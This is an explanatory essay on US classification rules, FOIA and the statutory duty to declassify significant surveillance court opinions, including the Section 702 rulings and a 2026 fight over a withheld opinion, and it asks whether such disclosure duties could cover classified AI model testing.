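# Laws that make secret programs report to the public, and whether they could work for classified AI development

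## How US secrecy works and what a duty to publish changes

The United States government keeps information secret mostly under rules that presidents write for the executive branch, and officials of that branch usually decide when to release it. But Congress has passed a few statutes that impose disclosure duties, which require the government to publish specified information about a secret program whether or not anyone asks for it. This can be a court opinion with passages blacked out, a yearly count, or the public part of a classified report. US government testing of the most advanced AI models moved into a classified process in June 2026, and Congress could in principle impose a disclosure duty covering the testers' findings. The record of the older duties offers some evidence of how well that would work, but understanding them requires knowing the ordinary rules of government secrecy.

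### Who can make something secret

Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the current classification rules. Presidents have issued orders of this kind since Truman in 1951, and the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both kept Obama's, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the subject. The order was still in force in August 2026, when Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), described it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules. ISOO is part of the National Archives and oversees the classification system.

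Very little of the US secrecy system is set by statute. Lauren Harper points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that the main exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. So a president can rewrite most of the system alone, and if Congress wants something published, it has to pass a law that works alongside rules it did not write.

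An official can classify information only if four conditions hold. First, the official must have "original classification authority", which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate it in writing. Second, the information must be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. Third, the information must pertain to one of eight subjects. Fourth, the official must judge that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if a leak could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

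The eight subjects are broad. They include military plans, intelligence methods and foreign relations, as well as scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. Findings about a dangerous AI model could easily fit any of the last three, especially since the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has called "pertains" "not a very demanding verb".

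Most classification decisions, though, are derivative, meaning that someone who quotes or summarizes classified material carries its markings into a new document, as the rules require. For 2017, ISOO reported 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. Harper adds that ISOO has published no government-wide figure since, because the agencies' data were too poor to use. Once an official rules that a certain type of test result is Secret, that marking will spread to every later document that repeats such a result, and nobody has to consider again whether disclosure would do harm.

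The order prohibits classifying information to hide a violation of law, to spare an agency embarrassment or to restrain competition. It also prohibits classifying basic scientific research unless the research clearly relates to national security. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information is supposed to leave it unclassified, but this rule creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. When only a small portion of a document is secret, the writer should move that portion into a classified addendum "whenever practicable", and a statute can make this a requirement.

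### How a secret ends

Whoever classifies something must set a date or event at which the secrecy ends. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25. At 25 years, records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically unless an agency head exempts them on one of nine grounds. Exemptions can keep a record classified for 50 years or even 75.

Information can be released earlier if the official who classified it, or that official's successor or supervisor, decides to release it. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the US intelligence agencies, can make that decision for intelligence sources and methods after consulting the agency concerned. Before release, officials go through the document and decide which parts can be public, a process called declassification review. If the document contains material from several agencies, each has a say, and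 Harper describes the State Department approving a document only for the CIA to overrule it. An agency head may also release information that still meets the test for secrecy, on the ground that the public interest outweighs the damage, but this decision, like the others, is entirely discretionary.

Officials with discretion over classified records can also choose to release many of them. On July 1, 2026, Lim (2026), in *Trump says he directed Pulte to 'declassify whatever you want'*, reported the president's instruction to Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence. A former official told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, that Pulte "could declassify a lot" if he did not care about ruining cyber exploits or getting people killed. Six weeks later, Matthew Petti argued in Reason's *Trump promised transparency. His administration keeps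 finding new ways to hide records* (2026) that the same administration was gradually weakening the laws that give the public a right to records. An administration can do both, because discretion to release some records does not oblige officials to release the ones they would rather keep secret.

In 2000, Congress tried a softer remedy than a duty to publish by creating the Public Interest Declassification Board. Its nine members review records but can only recommend releases to the president. The board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) calls for priority release of two sets of records from the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001: a 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings and seventeen interview transcripts. The commission wanted these records made public, but they were still classified more than two decades later.

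### Why a records request seldom opens a secret program

Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 1966. It requires agencies to publish their rules in the Federal Register, post certain other records online without being asked, and release the rest to anyone who requests them, subject to nine exemptions (Barczewski 2024, *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, Congressional Research Service).

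Agencies mostly rely on three FOIA exemptions to withhold records of secret programs. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers anything that another statute shields, if that statute leaves the agency no discretion or sets particular criteria for withholding. Exemption 5 protects internal memoranda that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, including much of the advice and argument that precede a decision. Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, would also matter wherever a company supplied the material. Agencies often claim several exemptions for the same records. In a 2026 case summarized by FOIA Advisor, a site that tracks rulings, a judge upheld both Exemption 1 and Exemption 3 for records about adding foreign corporations to an export-restrictions list. The judge also maintained that, where Exemption 3 applies, an agency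 need not separate and release the harmless parts of a record.

By law the courts are a strong check on classification, but in practice judges usually look no further if they find the agency's explanation "logical or plausible". In 1973 the Supreme Court read Exemption 1 as requiring judges to accept an agency's sworn statement that a document was properly classified. Congress promptly amended the law to make courts an independent check, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Donald F. Goldberg, Appellant, v. U.S. Department of State* (1987). Judges must now decide for themselves whether a document was properly classified, with the burden of proof on the agency, and may read the records in private.

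Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, tried to measure the effect of judges' deference by grading the government's written justifications in Exemption 1 cases from 0 to 3 and comparing the grades with the outcomes. When a justification fell below the courts' own stated standard, judges still upheld the secrecy 76.2% of the time, and the quality of the justification made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. I would treat that percentage as approximate, because the grades are one researcher's judgment and the sample includes only a random selection of cases from the D.C. Circuit, where a large share of these cases arise. Recent rulings look similar, though. In *Novak v. CIA*, summarized in *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026* (Mulvey, 2026), a judge accepted a "plausible" account of why records more than 50 years old were still sensitive and declined to look at the records.

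The Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*, was meant to keep agencies honest about the records they withhold. For each withheld record, according to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*, the agency must identify the document, name the exemption and explain what harm disclosure would do. A requester has no right to an index before suing, and an index is only as useful as its descriptions. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked the Defense Department for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran, and the dispute eventually covered 2,000 documents. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed special master examined a sample, and the department reviewed the documents again and released a number of them. Perlin writes that one contained the text of an Associated Press news report, which nothing in the department's index had indicated.

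Sometimes there is no index, because the agency will not say whether it has anything to list. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship in a CIA salvage operation. In *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability v. United States Department of Justice*, a privacy group had asked six agencies for records on surveillance involving 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. All six gave Glomar responses without searching their files. Judge Millett (2025) upheld the responses and held that the agencies did not have to search.

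The reasoning has some merit. If an agency answers "no records" about two people and refuses to answer about a third, the third person's contacts can infer that it may hold records on that person. The government makes a related argument, the "mosaic theory", that pieces of information that look harmless individually can reveal a secret when someone assembles them. Judges are poorly placed to tell when that is true, which is a good reason for them to defer to the government, but the argument could apply to almost any piece of information. The same ruling let the agencies rely on Exemption 1 without showing that they had set a declassification date or marked a reason for secrecy. *FOIA and Classification Procedures*, a 2025 commentary in Notice & Comment, objects that a later court would need those details to judge whether an old secret should still be kept.

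### Telling Congress and telling the public

Congressional committees oversee secret programs through classified briefings, and inspectors general investigate them from inside the agencies, with access that no outsider gets. For some purposes this oversight works better than publication, because an overseer can read the whole document, ask follow-up questions and threaten to cut the budget.

But overseers ordinarily cannot repeat what they learn. Members of both chambers of Congress have recently asked the Public Interest Declassification Board to review particular records, but the board can only make recommendations to the president. Unlike a closed briefing, publication lets outside experts check findings and show when they are wrong. People harmed by a program can learn enough to sue, and operators of vulnerable systems can repair them. Voters can also judge how diligent the overseers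 have been, which is otherwise left to the overseers themselves.

### Four kinds of duty and five questions

Disclosure duties come in four forms. The most direct requires officials to publish a document, usually after redacting (blacking out) the passages that stay secret. Readers get the original wording and can at least see where text is missing. The 2015 law on opinions of the secret surveillance court works this way.

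A duty to publish counts requires less disclosure. The agency reports the number of orders, targets and people affected, normally once a year. These numbers reveal little about any single operation, so agencies can tolerate publishing them, and figures from several years show trends. How informative they are depends on what the agency counts as a single order, target or affected person.

A split report has a public part and a classified part, either of which may be the annex. Because the public part is written for publication from the start, it can be far more readable than a redacted document. But it has no black bars to show where material was withheld, so a reader may have no idea what the classified part contains.

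The last form is a one-time order to open a set of records, typically about an event the public has argued over for years. These records are valuable in large part because officials wrote them without expecting publication. The order doesn't require the government to disclose anything about later events.

The form matters less than the terms, and five questions bring those out:

1. What triggers the duty?
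2. Who decides what is released?
3. By when?
4. What may officials hold back?
5. What happens if they ignore it?

Mandatory declassification review shows why the fifth belongs on the list. Under this procedure, set out in Obama's order, a request from a member of the public triggers an agency's review of a particular classified document. The agency that created the secret decides within time limits and may withhold whatever still meets the test for classification. If the agency refuses or doesn't respond, the requester can appeal to a panel of senior officials, whose rulings bind the whole government unless the president reverses them. Those are respectable answers, but according to ISOO, the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a time limit. Under ISOO's new guidance, the panel will vote on whether to send such cases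 back to the agencies that missed the limit.

### What counts as classified AI development

Classified AI development covers AI systems that the government builds or trains in secret, companies' work under classified contracts, and classified testing of commercial models. The testing has grown most visibly. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of the same month told the FBI and the DNI's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies. Information can be classified only if it is owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control.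 Contract work clearly qualifies, and a contractor who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide. A company's research on its own model, done at its own expense, ordinarily falls outside the classification order even if the results are alarming, while a government tester's notes on the same model can be Top Secret.

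## Surveillance court opinions: the 2015 duty to declassify

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, rules in secret on US national-security surveillance. Congress created it in 1978 to decide the government's requests to spy on individual foreign targets, much as an ordinary judge decides requests for search warrants. Usually only the government appears before it. For most of the court's history its opinions stayed classified, as did those of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals.

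The court's work changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has sued for many of the opinions, the court still decided individual requests but also became a "meta-arbiter" that approved mass surveillance programs or the procedures for running them. While a warrant mainly affects its target, a ruling on what a surveillance statute allows can affect anyone who uses a phone. Lawyers outside the government could not read these rulings or argue against them.

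### A secret meaning of "relevance"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" with an order from the FISA court. The government had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorized investigation, such as one into terrorism. It argued that a phone company's entire set of call records was relevant, because analysts could only find unknown associates of terrorists by searching the whole set. The court's judges accepted this, although nearly all the records concerned people with no connection to terrorism. An ordinary reader of the law would probably have thought it covered only records about a suspect or the suspect's contacts.

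The public found out in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a record of every call on its network for three months. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the order was part of a program that covered all the major phone companies and had existed secretly for nearly a decade.

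In October 2011, EFF sued under FOIA for the Justice Department's interpretation of Section 215 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice*). The department eventually agreed to release hundreds of pages, including FISA court opinions (ITPro, *Electronic Frontier Foundation forces NSA to reveal surveillance documents*), but only after the leak had made the program public.

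Once opponents could argue against the government's reading of "relevance", the federal appeals court in New York rejected it. The court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* (May 2015) that Congress had not authorized the call-records program. The USA FREEDOM Act, which became law on June 2, ended the program. Section 402 of the act, now 50 U.S.C. 1872, created a duty to declassify the surveillance court's important opinions. EFF's *Plaintiff's Reply in Support of Cross Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2018) quotes Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, the act's chief drafter, as saying that the section would bring "an end to secret laws".

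### What the statute requires

The duty covers "each decision, order, or opinion" of the FISA court or its appeals court that includes "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law". This leaves out nearly everything the court produces. EFF's brief put the total since 1978 at about 30,000 opinions and orders, and one of the court's judges had called only a "small handful" of them significant. The statute gives one example, a novel or significant interpretation of "specific selection term". That phrase came from the same 2015 act, which ended bulk collection by requiring the government to base its requests on a particular person, account or similar identifier.

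The statute does not define "significant" or say who decides which opinions qualify. In practice the executive branch decides, since it conducts the review. The duty also covers only opinions that interpret the law, so an opinion that described thousands of illegal searches but applied settled law to them would arguably be exempt. The public has learned about illegal searches largely because judges discuss them in the same opinions in which they interpret the law.

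The DNI must review each qualifying opinion for declassification, in consultation with the Attorney General. Both officials belong to the executive branch, which argued the case, and the judge who wrote the opinion has no part in the review. The DNI must then publish the opinion "to the greatest extent practicable", but "consistent with that review", and a redacted copy is enough. EFF conceded in its lawsuit that this language does not change the classification standard in Obama's order, so officials still decide what is properly secret.

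The DNI can waive publication if even a redacted copy would reveal too much. The DNI must first determine, after consulting the Attorney General, that a waiver is necessary to protect national security or properly classified intelligence sources or methods. The DNI must then publish an unclassified statement, written by the Attorney General, that summarizes the significant legal interpretation. The statement must describe the context and the interpretation of the legal authorities the court relied on, "to the extent consistent with national security", and must make clear that it is not part of the court's opinion. This compromise is sensible in principle, because the government may hide the facts of an operation but is still supposed to tell the public what the law now means. Its weakness is that the Attorney General, who writes the summary, heads the department that usually argued for the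 interpretation.

The 2015 act set no deadline. Congress added one on April 20, 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code now requires officials to finish the review as soon as practicable and within 180 days "after the commencement of such review". The section doesn't set a date by which the review must begin, so officials can delay the deadline by starting late, and an outsider usually can't tell when they started.

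Congress could have chosen a firmer starting date for the public release deadline, which runs from when reviewers begin their work. A neighboring section, added in 2008, required the Attorney General to send significant opinions to congressional committees within 45 days after the court issued them, a date recorded on each signed opinion.

Section 402 also contains no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue, which proved decisive in the argument over older opinions.

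### The fight over opinions from before 2015

The rulings that caused the scandal all came before the law. According to EFF, more than a year after the law passed, the government had not released any opinions from before June 2015 under the new duty. The government said it did not have to release them.

The Department of Justice's *Defendant's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2018) argues that Section 402 does not apply to opinions issued before the 2015 act. The section does not mention older opinions, and courts presume that a new law does not attach new duties to past events unless Congress clearly says so. A 2013 bill would have required declassification of certain opinions from the previous five years, but the 2015 act left out that language. When Congress wanted older opinions for its own committees in 2008, it explicitly required those from the previous five years. The department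 also argued that a law mentioning "specific selection term", a phrase new in 2015, could hardly be about opinions going back to 1978, and that judges and government lawyers had written the old opinions without expecting anyone to publish them.

EFF argued that "each" means every one, and that the law selects opinions by their content, regardless of date. Several sponsors had told the House that the section covered "all" significant opinions. The burden also wasn't large if only a handful of the 30,000 rulings were significant.

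The government's argument was stronger on the drafting history, particularly the abandoned look-back. Its point about "specific selection term" is weaker, because the phrase follows "including" in the statute and is only one example of a broader class. It would also be odd for Congress to set out to end secret law but leave existing secret law alone, and the sponsors' statements suggest that at least some members thought the law would cover existing opinions. Congress could have settled the question by adding a sentence on whether the duty applied to them.

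Without waiting for an answer, EFF filed a FOIA request in March 2016 for every significant opinion issued up to June 1, 2015, and sued in April. The government maintained that Section 402 did not apply, but agreed to search for opinions issued between 2003 and 2015, and found 79. It released 73 of them, in full or in part, in September 2017, January 2018 and August 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Among other things, the opinions showed that judges struggled to understand how the government's surveillance worked and that a company had long fought a mass surveillance order. EFF used the ordinary records law to obtain old opinions that the government said the new disclosure duty did not cover, but doing so took a lawsuit and more than two years.

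The government withheld all 46 pages of the last six opinions. An official from the DNI's office (ODNI) swore that several agencies had gone through them line by line and found nothing meaningful to release. She wrote that even the docket numbers and dates could help a sophisticated adversary by showing when a particular kind of collection was in use. EFF replied that the government could not properly withhold the opinions until it had either released them in part or published the summaries that Section 402 requires.

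Judge Gilliam (2019), in *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. United States Department of Justice*, ruled for the government. Both sides agreed that Section 402 gave nobody a right to sue, and the judge held that EFF could not enforce it indirectly through FOIA. Appeals courts had already rejected the same approach with the law on the Kennedy assassination records. A FOIA court can order an agency to release a wrongly withheld record, but it can't order the Attorney General to write a summary. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether Section 402 covers older opinions. He accepted the official's declaration as sufficiently detailed and declined to read the 46 pages himself.

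The government later released redacted versions of all six, more than seven years after the 2015 act. The release included a seventh opinion, which EFF reports the government admitted it should have disclosed during the lawsuit. One of the seven, from August 2008, allowed the NSA to use mobile subscribers' identifying numbers, as well as ordinary phone numbers, in its bulk collection of call records. In another, from March 2010, the court considered whether certain communications counted as "wire" or "radio" under the statute.

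The agencies probably withheld the documents in 2018 because they had asked whether they wanted to release them, and nobody with access had pushed them to separate the law from the operations. It's possible that nothing in those pages was safe to release then, but it seems unlikely that a legal question about the word "wire" was too dangerous to mention in 2018 and harmless a few years later. The government now regards these seven as the last of the historic significant opinions. EFF disagrees, because the search only went back to 2003 and the court had been sitting since 1978.

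### The claim of a constitutional right

The ACLU asked the FISA court itself to release its opinions. Americans have a First Amendment right to see many court records. Whether the right covers a particular type of record depends on whether those records have traditionally been open and whether public access helps the process work. The Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic, a Yale law clinic working with the ACLU, argued in its *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2015) that Section 402 helped their case on the second point, because Congress had now decided that publishing significant opinions was good for the court.

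The ACLU filed its first motion in June 2013. That September the court granted it in part and ordered a declassification review of some opinions on Section 215. The ACLU filed a second motion in November 2013 for opinions on other bulk collection, and a third in October 2016 for all novel or significant interpretations issued between September 11, 2001 and the 2015 act. Both later motions were held up by years of argument over whether the ACLU was entitled to request the opinions.

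In February 2020 Judge Rosemary Collyer held that the court had jurisdiction over the second motion but that the First Amendment gave the public no right to the material. The appeals court held in April that neither court had jurisdiction to consider such a claim. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the third motion for lack of jurisdiction in September 2020, and the appeals court agreed. On November 1, 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with Justices Gorsuch and Sotomayor dissenting, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Opinions and Orders of this Court*.

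After these rulings, someone who thinks the DNI has redacted too much or is taking too long cannot enforce Section 402 and cannot bring a First Amendment claim in the FISA court. They can still sue under FOIA, but the judge will defer to the agency's sworn account of the harm, as Judge Gilliam did.

### What the released opinions revealed

The duty has worked considerably better for opinions issued since 2015. The most informative ones concern Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This collection also picks up some Americans' messages. The court reviews the program's rules regularly, usually every year, and considers both their wording and how agencies have followed them. FBI staff may search the collected messages for an American's name or email address only if the search is reasonably likely to turn up foreign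 intelligence or evidence of a crime.

On October 18, 2018, Judge Boasberg held that the FBI was not meeting that standard. He found that its rules, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. As one example, The Daily Beast noted that the FBI ran 6,800 searches using Social Security numbers on a single day in December 2017. The judge also found that the FBI was violating a recent statutory requirement to record which of its search terms concerned Americans.

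The government appealed and lost on the record-keeping point in July 2019. The appeals court did not rule on the constitutional question. In August the FBI submitted new rules requiring its staff to write down why a search for an American met the standard before they read the contents of the results. The lower court approved the rules on September 4, 2019. The public could read about this only on October 8, when ODNI published *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2019).

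The court's next review, dated December 6, 2019, became public about nine months later. Judge Boasberg approved the program again, and ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2019 FISA Section 702 Certifications* stresses his finding that the FBI was keeping to its schedule for training and system changes. He also criticized FBI analysts who had paid too little attention to the standard for a search. Three days after the court issued the opinion, the Justice Department's inspector general published a report on surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The emptywheel blog post *The Latest Stinky 702 Opinion Bodes Poorly for the Next One* (2020) argues that, with the opinion still secret, the public debate focused on events three or four years old and neglected ongoing problems.

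The opinion with the greatest public impact was Judge Rudolph Contreras's, issued on April 21, 2022 and released on May 19, 2023. According to McBrien (2023) in Lawfare, it documented 278,000 improper uses of the Section 702 database. News accounts disagree about the period this covers, so the number is better treated as a measure of scale than as a rate. The people affected included crime victims, suspects in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, and people arrested during protests over the killing of George Floyd. In one case, the FBI searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023). According to the Cato Institute, one part of the FBI for more than three years looked up people named in local police homicide reports, including victims' relatives and witnesses.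 The judge described such searches as a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries", quoted in EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023).

The same opinion ran to 127 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI abused surveillance tool against Jan. 6 suspects*. Much of the part beginning on page 81 dealt with a new NSA surveillance technique, and the DNI kept that analysis classified. ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023) disclosed only that the court had allowed a sensitive technique against targets overseas, and that the NSA could reasonably expect it to pick up no Americans' communications. The court had also considered whether the technique met the statute's requirement that the information come from or with the help of a communications provider. Outsiders can see that this was the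 legal question but can't check the court's answer.

On the same day, ODNI released an opinion from September 2021 on a new FBI technique for physical searches. The public learned which four legal questions the court had asked, and that it had approved the searches with limits and ordered the FBI to destroy data belonging to people who were not targets. The technique itself stayed secret. Congress wrote Section 402 to expose novel interpretations of law, but these often concern novel techniques, which agencies have the strongest reasons to hide. The public version of the 2022 opinion described FBI misconduct in detail but revealed rather little about its new interpretation of the law.

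The delays varied enormously:

| Opinion issued | Released | Days | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2017 | May 10, 2017 | 14 | Renewal of Section 702 rules |
| October 18, 2018 | October 8, 2019 | 355 | FBI searches unlawful in practice |
| July 12, 2019 | October 8, 2019 | 88 | Appeal from the 2018 ruling |
| September 4, 2019 | October 8, 2019 | 34 | Approval of new FBI rules |
| December 6, 2019 | Early September 2020 | About 270 | Renewal; further FBI violations |
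| September 27, 2021 | May 19, 2023 | 599 | New physical search technique |
| April 21, 2022 | May 19, 2023 | 393 | 278,000 improper uses of the database |
| February 20, 2025 | August 19, 2025 | 180 | Refusal of new counternarcotics rules |
| March 18, 2025 | September 12, 2025 | 178 | Renewal of Section 702 rules |

Officials can evidently publish opinions quickly. They released the 2017 opinion within two weeks, when the NSA had just announced it was giving up a disputed kind of collection. They held the critical ruling published in 2019 for almost a year, through the appeal, and then released it together with the approval of the FBI's new rules. There was an argument for waiting until the appeal was over, but as a result the public learned of the violation and the remedy on the same day. The 2022 opinion also came out with a statement from ODNI that all the violations predated the FBI's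 main reforms.

The 2024 deadline seems to have helped. The two 2025 release dates, which ODNI (2026) gave with its yearly surveillance statistics, are 180 and 178 days after the court ruled. Officials apparently counted from about the date of the ruling, although the statute does not require it, and used nearly all the time available. Two opinions are a small sample, but both were released faster than the 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022 rulings on violations or new techniques.

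### Whether publication caused the reforms

In each of the main cases, agencies changed their behavior before the public knew there was a problem. The FBI's rules on written justifications took legal effect a month before the public could read the 2018 ruling. After later violations, the FBI began reforms in the summer of 2021, nearly two years before the 2022 opinion was released. Its searches for Americans had already fallen sharply by the time of that release. The court refused the new counternarcotics rules in February 2025 and approved a version in April, but the refusal stayed secret until August. Judges can withhold approval of an entire surveillance program, which gives them more immediate power over an agency than the press has.

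That is good evidence against the simple claim that embarrassment forced these fixes. For two reasons, it's weaker evidence that closed oversight alone would have produced them.

The closed oversight itself came partly from the 2013 leak. The outside lawyers whom the court had appointed to argue against the government in the 2018 case proposed the FBI's written justifications. Congress passed the 2015 act, which contained a section on appointing such lawyers, because of the leak. emptywheel's *How Twelve Years of Warning and Six Years of Plodding Reform* (2019) similarly argues that the court took 11 years to discover how the FBI's searches worked, and did so because of procedural changes in the meantime. Before the leak, the closed system had approved bulk collection for years.

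The other is anticipation. Since 2015 everyone involved has known that a significant opinion will probably become public. The Justice Department told Judge Gilliam that the surveillance court's judges can now take publication into account when they write. FBI lawyers can presumably do the same when they decide how quickly to fix a problem. The dates would not reveal this effect, because the reform would still come before publication. There is no direct evidence of how large the effect is.

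The court's order, the publicity and the expectation of further publication didn't prevent violations at first, though. The FBI searched for protesters in June 2020 and for people connected to the Capitol attack in 2021, well after ODNI had published the 2018 ruling and the FBI had promised to do better.

Publication probably mattered most in Congress. Members with access could already read about the abuses in the classified version of the 2022 opinion, which ODNI had given Congress. Publication let them discuss the abuses openly, and it let voters and advocacy groups press the members who had no access. Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023. Congress extended it briefly and then, in April 2024, renewed it for only two years. The renewal wrote additional rules for searches into statute and, with limited exceptions, banned FBI searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. It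 also added the 180-day deadline to the declassification duty.

Congress would have had to vote on Section 702 anyway, and some of these provisions might have passed without the 278,000 figure. But an agency can later undo its own internal rules, whereas the FBI cannot by itself lift the limits that Congress put on the searches once they were public.

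## The March 2026 surveillance opinion kept secret past its deadline

Congress's 2024 renewal of Section 702 lasted two years, so the program came up for renewal again in April 2026, a month after the surveillance court finished its latest review. The court had found problems, and some members of Congress wanted the public to read about them before the vote. Officials had released the two 2025 opinions within 180 days. By December 4, the 2026 opinion was still secret after 262 days and Section 702 had lapsed, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

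### What outsiders know about the ruling

The court issued its opinion on March 17, 2026, and approved the program for another year. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reported, citing an anonymous source, that the judge had objected to tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use to filter the collected messages.

The dispute is about what counts as a search. The 2024 law requires FBI staff to record a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search the messages for an American, and the Justice Department audits the search afterward. An agent can get much the same result with a filter, by starting with a foreign target's messages and narrowing them to the ones exchanged with a particular person, who may be an American. If filtering counts only as sorting results, the rules on searches don't apply.

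The court apparently held that the tools are subject to the same limits as other searches for Americans and ordered the agencies to rebuild them. This account comes from VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarizes an April *New York Times* report based on the administration's unclassified talking points.

The agencies had some warning. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers discovered that the FBI had a filtering tool whose searches nobody counted or audited. The department told the court that the FBI had switched it off in early 2025, and the public learned of this from the court's March 2025 opinion. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement, says that the FBI later used a similar tool, apparently with the department's approval, and that the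 NSA and CIA had their own versions.

The Brennan Center had not read the opinion and relied on two newspapers' accounts of it. Its charge of continuing, systematic violations may be right, but the same facts are consistent with a milder explanation, that government lawyers believed in good faith that a rebuilt filter fell outside the rules and the judge disagreed. Publishing the opinion would probably settle the question, since the court's earlier published opinions describe what the agencies told the judge and when.

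Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon who sits on the Intelligence Committee and can read the ruling, takes the harsher view. He wrote to colleagues on April 13 that the court had found "major compliance problems", and that the administration had not fixed them and was considering an appeal (Wyden, 2026). The Justice Department has since appealed parts of the ruling, according to a written question from Senator Alex Padilla that VPNLab.io cites.

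Wyden's letter also warned of a secret legal interpretation related to Section 702 that several administrations have relied on. According to sources in Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), this interpretation comes from a different classified opinion than the March ruling, though some reporters confused the two. The public doesn't know that opinion's date, so it can't tell whether the 2015 duty to declassify applies.

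### The deal of April 30

By April 30 Congress had already postponed the program's expiry once, and it was now due to expire that night. Wyden asked the Senate to pass a bill that would extend Section 702 for three weeks and require officials to declassify the March ruling within about two weeks, though they could still redact sources and methods. According to the Senate record on congress.wiki (2026), he argued that the law already required publication and that his bill only moved it ahead of the vote.

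Wyden asked for unanimous consent, so any senator could block the bill, and Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, did. Cotton wanted at least 45 days because the Senate was about to take a week off and members could discuss the details only in secure rooms. He also accused Wyden of distorting classified material and warned that there might be "consequences". The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers* points out that the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor.

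Later that day Wyden accepted the 45-day extension in return for a letter from Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, to the DNI and the acting attorney general. The two senators would write that they "expect" the review to be finished and the opinion released within 15 days. The House then passed the extension 261 to 111, and Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* said the arrangement would "guarantee" declassification.

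The bill, as printed on congress.wiki (2026), moves the expiry date from April 30 to June 12 and does not mention the opinion. Cotton and Warner could not release the opinion themselves, so they had promised only to ask for its release. The American Prospect (2026) noted on May 11 that the two departments could still refuse. The departments did not release the opinion by May 15. The next day, Ron Wyden's office complained in *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership* that the executive branch had "ignored" the committee's leaders.

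Wyden's original bill might not have worked either, because officials can miss a date in a statute as easily as one in a letter. But it would have set a fixed legal deadline for this opinion, which would have avoided the later argument over when the 180 days ended.

### A lapse that left the surveillance running

In early June Wyden left a classified letter describing the court's findings at Senate Security, the office where senators and cleared staff can read secret documents, and urged the senators who would vote to read it. Dick Durbin, another Democrat who had read the ruling, told the Senate that it would change members' view of the surveillance law and Americans' rights.

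Section 702 lapsed on June 12 because Congress did not renew it. Other disputes contributed at least as much to the lapse as the administration's decision to keep the opinion secret. *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the lapse to a months-long standoff over privacy and over who would lead the intelligence agencies. President Trump had just made Bill Pulte acting DNI, and the Senate Republican Leader's office later collected statements from Democrats who had made replacing Pulte a condition of renewal.

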